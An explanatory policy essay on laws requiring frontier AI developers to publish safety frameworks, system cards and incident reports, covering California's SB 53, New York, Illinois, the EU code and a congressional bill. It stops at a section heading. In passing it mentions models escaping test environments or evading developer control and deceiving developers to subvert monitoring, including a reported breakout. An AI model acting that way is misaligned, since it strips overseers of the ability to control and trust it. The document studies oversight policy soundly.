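# Public disclosure as a condition for verifying AI safety claims, holding companies to account and informing users

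## What AI companies publish about safety, and what the law requires

Public disclosure in AI regulation means that a company publishes information about the risks of its models, rather than giving it only to a regulator or an auditor. Since September 2025, California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law that requires the largest developers to publish some information and report other information confidentially. The European Union has a code of practice with similar aims, and bills in the US Congress would create a national requirement. Supporters of publication usually argue that companies must publish safety information before anyone else can check their claims, hold them to account or choose well among their products. Critics respond that inspectors could check the claims confidentially, or that disclosure rules change little in practice.

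### What a developer knows and outsiders do not

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, know a great deal about those models that outsiders cannot observe. Their staff have tested the models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons or breaking into computer networks, and have seen the bad results as well as the good. They have attacked the models' safeguards and counted how often the attacks succeeded. They know about near misses, such as a model leaving its test environment or someone trying to steal a model. They may also have used a model internally for months, to write code or run research, before the public learned it existed.

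Outsiders can gather real evidence by using the finished product, but they tend to miss rare failures. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in 100,000 conversations, a researcher who runs 500 trials has about a 0.5 percent chance of seeing it. A company that handles ten million conversations a day would collect about a hundred examples daily. A parent wondering about the same chatbot can at best read one child's conversations.

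Even a skilled tester needs information and access that the public lacks. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff from the evaluation group METR, describes what the EU's code asks developers to give a model's evaluators. This may include the model's internal activations, its chains of thought (the reasoning text it writes before an answer), a version with minimal guardrails, the training data and the results of earlier tests. The code also recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days of access before release.

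Companies close part of this gap themselves, mostly by publishing two kinds of document. A safety framework is a policy on how the company will test for severe risks and what it will do at each level of risk. A system card accompanies a particular model and describes its tests, results and safeguards; some laws call a similar document a transparency report. Both contain safety claims, which are statements about how risky a model or product is or how the company manages the risk. Companies began publishing these documents voluntarily, and did so unevenly. In the findings of *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the California Legislature acknowledged that the major developers had already made published frameworks an industry practice, but said that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient."

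Other documents have fewer readers. A company may send a regulator a report of a safety incident, which is roughly an event in which a model causes or nearly causes serious harm, escapes its developer's control or is stolen. Each law defines such incidents differently, and the differences matter. A company may also open its internal records to an independent third-party auditor, who then reports conclusions to others. Safety information therefore has three audiences: the public, the regulator and the auditor. In practice, the public audience is mostly intermediaries (journalists, watchdogs, rating bodies, researchers and advocacy groups) who read long technical documents and pass on what matters to everyone else.

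### What disclosure is supposed to achieve

Arguments for disclosure run together three purposes that need different things from a document.

To check whether a safety claim is true, a reviewer needs the method and results of the test behind it, and preferably enough detail to repeat it. If a company says only that a model "passed" its evaluation for biological risk, a reviewer can check almost nothing.

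Accountability means that a company faces some consequence, such as a fine, a lawsuit, a lost contract or bad press, when it breaks a promise or conceals a danger. The information this requires need not be scientific. It is enough to have a company's clear promise not to release a certain kind of model without a certain safeguard, and evidence that it released one without it.

Informed choice means using safety information to decide which product to use, or whether to use one. To do this, parents, customers and other users need plain statements that they can compare across companies. A two-hundred-page system card may be what a researcher wants but no help to a parent.

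The statutes mention all three purposes. Illinois requires companies to supply their risk summaries in machine-readable form "to facilitate verification of model claims." The California Legislature found that transparency can advance "accountability, competition, and public trust" and linked it to consumer protection. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of the California law with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes a further aim that is less often mentioned. Disclosures can supply evidence for the next law, which is useful because governments have to decide about AI before they know much about its risks.

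The claim that publication must come first means that publication is necessary for verification, accountability and informed choice, but not necessarily sufficient. If every developer published complete test results and no one read them, the claim could still be true, because supporters of disclosure could say that readers, competent agencies and penalties are also needed. The claim would be false if someone verified a safety claim, punished a company or chose well even though the company had published nothing. For example, an agency that inspects a developer in secret and fines it for what it finds would be a counterexample for accountability.

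Public disclosure can also be necessary for one purpose but not another. An auditor who has signed a secrecy agreement can still verify a safety claim. Customers cannot act on information they never receive, though the auditor's verdict might be enough for them without the evidence behind it. Much of the dispute is about whether the evidence itself has to be public, or only a trustworthy conclusion drawn from it.

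### California's SB 53: origins and coverage

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is the template for the other state laws. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier, more demanding bill, SB 1047, and convened a working group on frontier models, which published its final report in June 2025. SB 53 puts that report's recommendations into law. In a committee analysis, the California State Assembly described SB 53 as much narrower than SB 1047 and "very light-touch," using transparency to secure safety and accountability. Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

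Coverage depends first on computing power. A foundation model is a general-purpose model with broad training that suits a wide range of tasks. It counts as a frontier model if its training, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, took more than 10^26 computing operations. Anyone who trains a frontier model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. Most of the duties apply to large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

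The law also covers only catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. Risks from information that the public could find elsewhere in much the same form do not count.

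This limit matters for informed choice. A chatbot that encourages one teenager to self-harm falls far below the threshold of 50 people, so SB 53 doesn't require a company to publish anything about that danger. To address such risks, Utah's HB 286 proposed to require a child protection plan, a published policy on how a company assesses and reduces its chatbot's risks to minors. A separate California statute, AB 2013, covers training data.

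### What SB 53 makes public

A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework on its website. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten matters, including four that concern assessing and safeguarding a model: the capability thresholds at which it might pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards chosen after assessing that risk, the review of the assessment and safeguards before release or extensive internal use, and the use of third parties to evaluate the risk and safeguards. The framework must also cover the company's security against theft of unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model), its response to incidents, its internal governance, its adoption of national and international standards, and its rules for updating the framework. It must also address the risk from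 models that the company uses internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

Under SB 53, a large developer that fails to comply with its own published framework is liable to a civil penalty. Before the law, a framework was a voluntary promise that the company could quietly drop. Publication now creates a standard against which the state can judge the company, but the company still writes that standard. SB 53 sets no minimum threshold and no mandatory safeguard. It requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, so a developer that promises little has few commitments it could be penalized for breaking. The company must review the framework at least once a year and may change it at any time. If a change is material, the company has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, so readers may learn of a weaker commitment weeks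 after it took effect.

The other public document is the transparency report, which a developer must publish before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller frontier developers need only give their website, a way to contact them, the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use, none of which would let anyone verify a safety claim. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under the framework. A system card that contains all this satisfies the requirement.

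The statute limits disclosure in two ways. First, companies have to publish only summaries, so they can keep the test data, failed attempts and exact methods private. They can also redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish. Second, companies have to publish a transparency report only when they deploy a model, which the statute defines as letting a third party use, modify or copy it, or build it into other software. A model used only inside the company doesn't require a report, however capable it is.

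### What goes only to the state

SB 53 requires confidential reporting on models in internal use. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from such use. The office must restrict access to staff with a specific need to know, and the summaries are exempt from the California Public Records Act, which normally lets journalists and citizens request state documents.

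Any frontier developer, large or small, must also report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report need only include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use. Members of the public can file reports too, through a mechanism the office must set up.

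The definition is narrower than its name suggests, because three of its four categories require actual harm. Unauthorised access to a model's weights, theft of the weights, and loss of control over a model count only if they cause death or bodily injury. The third category is harm from a catastrophic risk that comes to pass, which may be more than $1 billion in property damage with nobody hurt. The fourth requires no harm, and covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its own developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. If someone stole a frontier model but had not yet done any harm with it, the developer would not have to report the theft under this provision.

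These reports, like the internal-use summaries, are exempt from public-records requests. The office or the Attorney General may pass them to the Legislature, the Governor, federal authorities or other state agencies. The public gets an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information, the first of which is due on January 1, 2027. An intermediary will be able to learn from it that incidents occurred, but the report need not name the companies involved. The California Legislature explained in the act that the incident reports are kept secret because they might contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

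### False statements, whistleblowers and fines

Companies can publish false information under a disclosure law, so SB 53 also restricts what they may say. Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or their management of that risk, and large developers also may not make such statements about compliance with their own frameworks. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. The rule is not limited to the mandatory documents, so on its wording a blog post or an executive's interview could break it.

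But nobody can prove a statement false without knowing the truth, and SB 53 does not require developers to open their records to an inspector or hire an auditor. A developer's framework must describe its approach to third-party assessment, but the law does not require the assessment itself. Ziosi calls California's approach "trust but verify": companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and government bodies verify the claims. The statute spells out the trust at much greater length than the verification, and the Carnegie study itself concludes that California will have to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment.

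For now the state depends heavily on insiders. SB 53 protects "covered employees," those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not use contracts to stop them from reporting a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or retaliate against them for doing so. They may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with power to act on the problem, but the list does not include journalists. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter.

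In court, the employee must show that the protected report more likely than not contributed to the employer's action. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. Kodama and Chen point out that California's general labour law also protects any employee in the state, whatever the job, who tells the government about a reasonably suspected violation of SB 53, such as a false public statement. These insider reports are also confidential, apart from an anonymised annual summary by the Attorney General.

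Only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty, which may reach $1 million per violation depending on severity. For a company just over the revenue threshold, the maximum fine for one violation is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller one that hid an incident would break the law but owe no fine under that clause.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

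New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul objected that the original act imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity," and on March 27, 2026, she signed amendments that align it with California's SB 53. The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

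Much of the amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's law word for word, but some requirements differ. A large developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic in its framework, whereas California's law requires it to describe how it "approaches" them. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe that it has occurred. Large developers must also file a statement of who owns them. A new office in the Department of Financial Services runs the scheme and may consider additional reporting or publication requirements by regulation, including information after an incident. New York can therefore widen disclosure without new legislation, which may prove more important than the deadlines. The act has no whistleblower provisions of its own.

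Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Illinois is the first state to require a yearly independent audit, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). From January 1, 2028, a large developer must hire an auditor with no financial interest in the company and may not make payment depend on the result. It must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of the developer's published documents. To protect its secrets, the company may require the auditor to read the materials on its premises and take no notes.

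Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor examines the company's internal controls and its compliance with the act's framework and disclosure duties. The audit need not determine whether the model is safe. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company publishes a summary and a redacted copy. The copy it must send to the state is also redacted, so the state and the public rely on the auditor to review the full record.

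Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three states have created "a de facto national compliance standard," because developers of frontier models will operate in all of them. That seems right for the core duties. The firm also describes the anonymous reporting channel with monthly updates as new in the Illinois law, but SB 53 already has a nearly identical provision.

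The EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. The Act's safety requirements apply to companies that train a model with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and deploy it in the EU, unless the European AI Office grants a waiver. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed the Code's safety chapter. Meta declined, and companies that decline must show compliance by other adequate means. In January 2026, Kodama and Chen wrote that the European Commission would start enforcement in August 2026.

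The code also divides information differently between the public and the authorities. Signatories give their frameworks and model reports to the AI Office. Under Measure 10.2, they publish summarised versions only to the extent necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The code's incident reporting rules go further than California's. Signatories must report the theft of model weights within five days, whether or not anyone has been harmed, and supply an analysis of the root cause, the chain of events and the corrective measures.

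| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (AI Safety Measures Act) | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 | August 2025 for signatories; enforcement from August 2026 |
| Training threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations (AI Act) |
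| Revenue line for the fuller duties | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million | None |
| Safety framework | Public | Public, "in detail" | Public | To the AI Office; public summary where necessary |
| Report on each new model | Public | Public | Public; risk summaries machine-readable | To the AI Office; public summary where necessary |
| Risk from internal use | Confidential summary, normally quarterly | Confidential summary, normally quarterly | Confidential summary, normally quarterly | A factor in the reports to the AI Office |
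| Incident reports to the authorities | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Outside examination | No duty | No duty | Yearly compliance audit; redacted report public | External evaluators for new models, with exceptions |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for risk staff | No provision | Protection for risk staff | Commitment not to retaliate |
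| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (AI Act) |

### The bills in Congress

No federal statute imposes comparable duties. The most developed proposal is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced with four colleagues on July 23, 2026. The House referred it to two committees the same day, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action by September 9. The bill will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

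The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) broadly resembles the Illinois law but would apply nationally. It would require a public framework, a public report on each model, a yearly compliance audit and confidential incident reports within 72 hours. It defines a large developer mainly by spending, with thresholds of at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and more than $50 million in revenue. Its main duties would therefore cover a company with little revenue and a huge training budget, unlike those in the state laws. Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period would also have to retain a licensed verification organisation. That organisation would judge whether the company's risk management is adequate, which is harder than checking whether the company has followed its own plan, and report to the Commerce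 Department at least every six months. Each day of a continuing violation would count separately towards penalties of up to $1 million.

The bill differs from SB 53 in two ways that affect disclosure. Its definition of an incident does not require injury, so companies would have to report any loss of control over a frontier model and any theft of its weights. But its rule against false statements is weaker, because it covers only what a company knowingly misstates in its transparency report and would not cover a misleading interview.

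The sponsors' announcement, Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), shows how easily people confuse public disclosure with confidential reporting. Representative Erin Houchin, a co-sponsor, said an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that same week, and called this "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors." Under the bill, the developer would report such an event confidentially to the Commerce Department. State attorneys general who opted in would receive the report, and Congress and the President would get anonymised totals once a year. More officials would receive information than under present law, but the bill would not give any of it to the public.

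Other disclosure measures have drawn less attention. The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act (H.R. 8094) shares its title with a 2023 House bill that would have required the Federal Trade Commission to set standards for what developers disclose about their training data and methods. In September 2026, the news outlet Semafor reported on another disclosure bill.

The most bitter dispute is over the power to override state law. In June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Allison Mollenkamp of CQ Roll Call noted that Trahan had already faced significant pushback over the idea. Ten days after the release, the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls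 facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that industry, civil society and labour groups opposed the draft.

The FRONTIER Act would override state law on fewer subjects, but its override has no expiry date. States could no longer adopt or enforce requirements that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party auditing or incident reporting. These are the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws, although the word "new" leaves some room for argument about whether the override covers statutes already in force. The sponsors argue that developers need one clear standard in place of a patchwork of state laws. The three states' laws are already fairly similar, however, and share much of their text. A permanent override would also stop a state from trying stricter rules, such as the extra publication duties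 that New York's new office may consider.

States would keep their generally applicable laws and their power over how people and businesses use AI systems. They could also still pass laws that protect minors from harm by AI, so a state could require a child protection plan.

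## The case that public disclosure must come first

The state laws on frontier AI make companies publish first and leave most of the checking for later. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), from the working group that Governor Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047, contains one of the fullest defences of that order. The group calls transparency "a fundamental prerequisite of social responsibility and accountability." It accepts that transparency is often not enough by itself, but argues that other safeguards have little information to work with until companies disclose what they know.

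### An argument for each purpose

The argument about verification is that outsiders cannot check a company's safety claim until the company discloses its evidence, because anyone who doubts the claim has to look at the tests behind it, and the company holds nearly all of that evidence.

Accountability depends on comparing what a company promised with what it did. A company that has never said which dangerous abilities would make it hold back a model can release any model without breaking its word. If it has a policy but keeps it private, it can rewrite the policy after the fact and nobody outside will notice. Outsiders can therefore hold a company to a promise only if the promise was on public record before the company acted.

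The simplest argument is that people can only base their choices on information they have. If only the makers of two chatbots know which one more often gives dangerous advice to minors, a parent will choose between them on price, features or reputation, and will have to guess which is safer. Bommasani and colleagues describe transparency as "a necessary but insufficient condition for consumers to make informed decisions."

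These arguments show only that someone outside the company needs information. Bommasani and colleagues give a reason to inform the public, which is that citizens, journalists, academics and civil society groups are often the first to notice that a technology is doing harm, especially when governments have few staff to look for it. If nobody can tell in advance which outsider will spot the problem, it makes sense to let all of them look. The working group concluded that policy "should often prioritize public-facing transparency." It also allowed that disclosure to an agency or a credible auditor may be appropriate in some cases, so its position is less absolute than the word "prerequisite" suggests.

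### Why a careful company might publish without a law

A company with a safer product has an obvious reason to say so, so it is fair to ask why the law needs to require disclosure. Two well-known results in economics support opposite conclusions on this question.

George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) analyses markets in which sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. Its main example is used cars, where a lemon is a car with hidden faults. Suppose cars are worth anything from 0 to 100 to their owners, with equal numbers at every value, and each is worth 50% more to a buyer. At a price of 80, only the owners of cars worth 80 or less to them will sell. Those cars are worth 40 on average to their owners and 60 to buyers, so nobody will pay 80. A lower price fails in the same way, because the owners of the best remaining cars then refuse to sell. Nobody trades, even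 though every car is worth more to buyers than to its owner.

A developer that spends heavily on safeguards is in much the same position as someone selling a good used car. If customers can't see the difference, they won't pay more for it, and a rival that skipped the safeguards can charge just as much.

In separate papers in 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom concluded that sellers will disclose their quality voluntarily if they can prove it at no cost. Dranove and Jin (2010) explain the result in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*. Suppose AI companies' safety is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Buyers pay what a company's product is worth if they know its safety, and otherwise pay the average worth of all the silent companies' products. If every company is silent, each gets 50, so every company above 50 does better by proving its safety. Once those companies disclose, the silent ones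 average 25, so every company between 25 and 50 gains by disclosing too. The average keeps halving until only a company at zero has nothing to gain. Economists call this process unravelling. Buyers then treat silence as a sign of the worst quality, and a law that compels disclosure would only add expense.

Now suppose proof costs 10, perhaps in staff time or in secrets that rivals can use. A company of quality q keeps q − 10 if it discloses. If every company below a threshold t stays silent, buyers value each of them at t/2. A company at the threshold gains the same either way, so t − 10 = t/2, and t = 20. A company at 30 discloses, because it keeps 20 rather than 10. A company at 15 would keep only 5 by disclosing, so it stays silent and gets 10. The threshold is twice the cost, and once the cost reaches 50, no company gains by disclosing.

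The cost of disclosure is still a poor argument for a mandate on its own. Buyers in this example already know that the fifth of companies that stay silent are worth 10 on average, and a law would make each of those companies spend 10 to report its exact value. Dranove and Jin cite a 1982 paper by Boyan Jovanovic, which showed that when cost is the only thing stopping disclosure, making it compulsory leads to more disclosure than is best for society. The case for a mandate therefore has to rest on a problem other than cost.

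### Why silence can pay in AI safety

Dranove and Jin list eight assumptions behind unravelling and call several of them strong. They also count a seller's own statements as disclosure only if someone can independently verify them, which is the first point where AI safety departs from the model. A car manufacturer measures fuel economy and reports it in a standard format, but no comparable measurement supports a statement that a model is unlikely to help someone build a biological weapon. A careless developer can publish the same statement as a careful one, so the careful one gains little by publishing it and unravelling does not begin.

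The model also assumes that sellers know the quality of what they sell. Developers know more about their AI models than anyone else, but Bommasani and colleagues judge that developers can't fully understand the technology, particularly its risks, by themselves. A company that says nothing about a danger may therefore have found something bad, or may never have looked. Buyers can't tell which, so a company can hide bad results by staying silent.

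Buyers may also be too trusting of companies that disclose nothing. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which one player held private information and decided whether to share it with another. Players shared good news and withheld bad news, and many receivers were not sceptical enough of silence, at least without repeated feedback on their mistakes. This was a simple laboratory game, but customers of AI companies are probably worse placed than its players, since someone who trusts a company that says nothing about the risk of a rare catastrophe may get no feedback until it happens.

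The result of the worked example changes a lot if some buyers are too trusting. Suppose disclosure is again free, but half the buyers assume that any silent company is average for the industry, at 50, while the other half reason correctly. If companies below t stay silent and each earns the average of what the two groups would pay, silence is worth 25 + t/4. Setting that equal to t puts the threshold at about 33. A third of the companies now say nothing, and the trusting buyers pay 50 for products worth about 17 on average, so a mandate would do some good.

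The most serious failure is that an unsafe model can harm many people besides the customer who pays for it. A law firm that licenses a model to draft contracts is in no more danger than anyone else if a stranger uses the same model to help make a pathogen. Even a perfectly informed customer would therefore pay too little for safety, because most of the benefit goes to other people. Bommasani and colleagues make a related point when they compare AI with seat belts and cigarettes. People can make themselves much safer by buckling up or quitting smoking, but they can't opt out of AI's effects on society as a whole.

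Companies may also share an interest in keeping quiet. Dranove and Jin explain that no cigarette manufacturer wanted to publicise the long-term harm of smoking, even if its own brand was less harmful than others, because the news would have put people off cigarettes altogether. An AI company that described a frightening test result might likewise reduce demand for every company's models, including its own.

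Developers' behaviour has looked little like unravelling. Meta and OpenAI fell from the top two places to the bottom two among the six companies that Stanford researchers scored for general transparency every year from 2023 to 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.

Advocates conclude that the law has to compel disclosure, and the economics of information gives a further reason. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) describes transparency about AI companies' practices as "an essential public good," and the phrase also fits in the economist's sense, because any number of people can use a published safety report without using it up. No single customer has much reason to bear the whole cost of getting that information from the company, so customers bargaining one by one will get less of it than they would collectively want.

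A disclosure mandate would prevent companies from staying silent, which addresses both buyers who trust companies that say nothing and an industry that would rather not discuss its problems. But customers won't pay to reduce a risk to strangers just because they are told about it, so information about third-party harm has to reach voters, regulators and courts. A mandate also doesn't by itself make a claim verifiable.

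Mandatory disclosure could even reduce what companies know. Dranove and Jin describe theoretical work in which firms that must publish whatever they find choose to investigate less. A drug company, for example, might run fewer studies of side effects. SB 53 could have this effect because it requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments but lets them choose the tests. Disclosure laws probably need to require testing as well.

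### Who makes the case, and where they differ

Bommasani and colleagues rely heavily on history. Tobacco companies confirmed in their own research that smoking was harmful, while from 1954 they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. Their internal documents came out mainly through lawsuits, which ended in a 1998 settlement with 52 state and territorial attorneys general. Under the settlement, the companies owed an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years. In the other example, from the oil industry, ExxonMobil researchers modelled future warming with considerable accuracy while the company told the public that such projections were speculative. The working group says explicitly that it is not attributing the same motives to AI companies.

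These histories support the argument about accountability better than the one about verification. Independent researchers had linked smoking to lung cancer by the 1950s, and academic climate projections agreed with ExxonMobil's. People could learn that the products were dangerous without seeing the companies' files, which added proof that the companies knew. AI may be a stronger case for disclosure than tobacco was, because scientists could study smokers without a cigarette company's permission, but no outsider can study a model that a developer uses only internally.

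Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, asked for a disclosure law in July 2025, before SB 53 passed. In *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), the company proposed that the largest developers publish a safety framework, certify that they are following it, and release a system card with each new model. The law would make it illegal to lie about compliance. Anthropic suggested that it might cover companies with around $100 million in annual revenue or around $1 billion in annual research or capital spending.

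Anthropic's reasoning is more pragmatic than the California working group's. It argued that evaluation methods go out of date within months, so rigid technical standards would be counterproductive, and that publication is a workable interim step while experts develop better standards. It also argued that a law would stop companies from withdrawing their voluntary disclosures as models became more powerful, and would help the public tell responsible practices from irresponsible ones. Anthropic had an interest in such a law because it already published the kind of documents the law would require. Like a company above the threshold in the worked example, it would have to change little, while its less forthcoming rivals would have to disclose more.

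Within a year, Anthropic (2026) wrote in its *Advanced AI Framework* that transparency alone "is not sufficient for advanced AI" and proposed compulsory tests for four categories of catastrophic risk. These tests would partly address the worry about companies that choose not to look for such risks. Developers would also have to give independent evaluators access to unredacted reports, and the evaluators would publish their own reviews.

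Under the proposal, a developer would also publish a risk report at least every six months that lets readers follow most of the reasoning behind its risk assessment. Readers should be able to reach a similar overall conclusion about the level of risk to the one they would reach with all of the company's information. This standard is far more demanding than SB 53's requirement for summaries, and it is useful because it defines what a disclosure has to achieve and leaves the format open. But Anthropic would still send reports of critical safety incidents only to the government, exempt from public-records laws.

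Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings companies together with academics and advocacy groups, objects to relying on private disclosure. In its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts*, Jacob Pratt and Albert Tanjaya complain that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly lead to information being shared privately instead of publicly. They argue that private disclosure alone cannot create the trust and accountability that public disclosure makes possible. They reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports to see what 13 organisations had made public about the effects of their models after release. They found that the public has more information than ever about how people use AI and how it may affect jobs, but does not know how common harms and serious incidents are. For example, companies report child sexual abuse material, but the prevalence of other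 kinds of misuse remains unknown.

The review is good evidence that a lot of information is missing from the public record, but weaker evidence that publishing it would produce trust or accountability, which Pratt and Tanjaya mostly assume. Still, they seem right to prefer publication for incident rates. A regulator can learn from a confidential report about one accident, but parents, insurers and rival developers need to know how often such accidents happen, and an aggregate figure would reveal few secrets.

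In July 2026 the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, filed a brief defending California's law on training data against a challenge by the developer xAI. The institute argues in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) that large companies control information about how their systems work and how they affect what people read and hear, and that disclosure laws let people make informed decisions "as both consumers and citizens." People at risk from a model they have never used can't protect themselves by switching to another, but as citizens they can vote and press their representatives for stricter rules.

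Chris MacKenzie, spokesman for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Bloomberg Government that transparency gives companies an incentive to "race to the top" on safety, privacy and good safeguards (*AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework*, 2026). The group supports H.R. 8094, which would direct the Federal Trade Commission to set disclosure requirements for the largest models.

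Bommasani and colleagues use the same phrase but say the race begins when companies' safety measures are both public and verified, because departures from good practice then become obvious. Without verification, companies might compete to publish the most reassuring document. Companies also need a reward for winning, and customers who bear little of the risk may not provide one. Even if customers do, firms may improve whatever they have to disclose and cut back on everything else, as Dranove and Jin note. For example, companies competing to reduce catastrophic risk could leave their chatbots' treatment of teenagers no better, or make it worse.

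### Whether publication is strictly a precondition

Some supporters put the claim very strongly, such as Ben Rashkovich of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a legal nonprofit, who says in Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* that "transparency is the floor for AI governance, not the ceiling." Taken literally, this means that nothing else in AI governance can work without transparency, but audits, lawsuits, leaks and whistleblowers also reveal facts about companies, sometimes when the company had published nothing useful beforehand.

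The case for requiring publication is weakest for verification, because an auditor bound to secrecy can check the claims. The public can't then check the auditor's work, which is a reason to publish but doesn't make publication a precondition for verification.

It is harder to show that accountability requires publication. Tobacco companies paid enormous sums in a settlement without having voluntarily published their research, so a company can face consequences without disclosure. But the settlement came more than forty years after the first strong evidence, and the lawsuits depended on people who were already ill. For the catastrophic risks that SB 53 covers, a remedy available only after people are harmed is close to useless. Publication's advantage over lawsuits is mostly that it allows earlier action, but confidential supervision can allow this too, because a company can make an enforceable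 promise to a regulator in private and the regulator can act on it before anyone gets hurt.

Whistleblowers often depend on publication, so they can't fully replace it. Bommasani and colleagues point out that many laws protect only employees who report illegal conduct, and that a company can release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law. An employee who reveals such a breach may have no protection. Anthropic proposed the ban on false statements about compliance with a safety framework partly so that employees who report such statements can rely on existing whistleblower law. A published promise also makes a leak more informative, because a memo about a skipped test means little to a journalist who doesn't know that the company had promised to run it.

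Regulators can fail too, and the public can't hold them to account without some disclosure. If a company makes its promises in private and the agency quietly excuses it from keeping them, voters can't blame either one. A public record of the agency's decisions might be enough, though, without the company's technical evidence.

Only informed choice strictly requires public disclosure, and even then a published verdict may be enough. Dranove and Jin recount that in 1894 American fire insurers set up the bureau that became Underwriters Laboratories, which tested electrical fittings for a fee and reported whether they were safe. If the laboratory is honest, someone buying a lamp needs to know only that it passed, not to see the laboratory's notes. A parent choosing a chatbot could likewise rely on a trustworthy rating of how it treats children. The state laws on frontier models don't require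 such a rating, and they cover catastrophic risks, which a parent can't escape by choosing a different product.

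## The objection from trade secrets and free speech

A developer could accept most of the case for disclosure and still object that the state is making it give away something valuable. Developers spend heavily on finding good training data, learning how to clean and mix it, and designing tests that expose a model's weaknesses. Much of that knowledge is worth money only while rivals lack it. Nobody can make it secret again after it is published, and a rival outside the law's jurisdiction can use it without publishing anything in return.

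### What publication could cost

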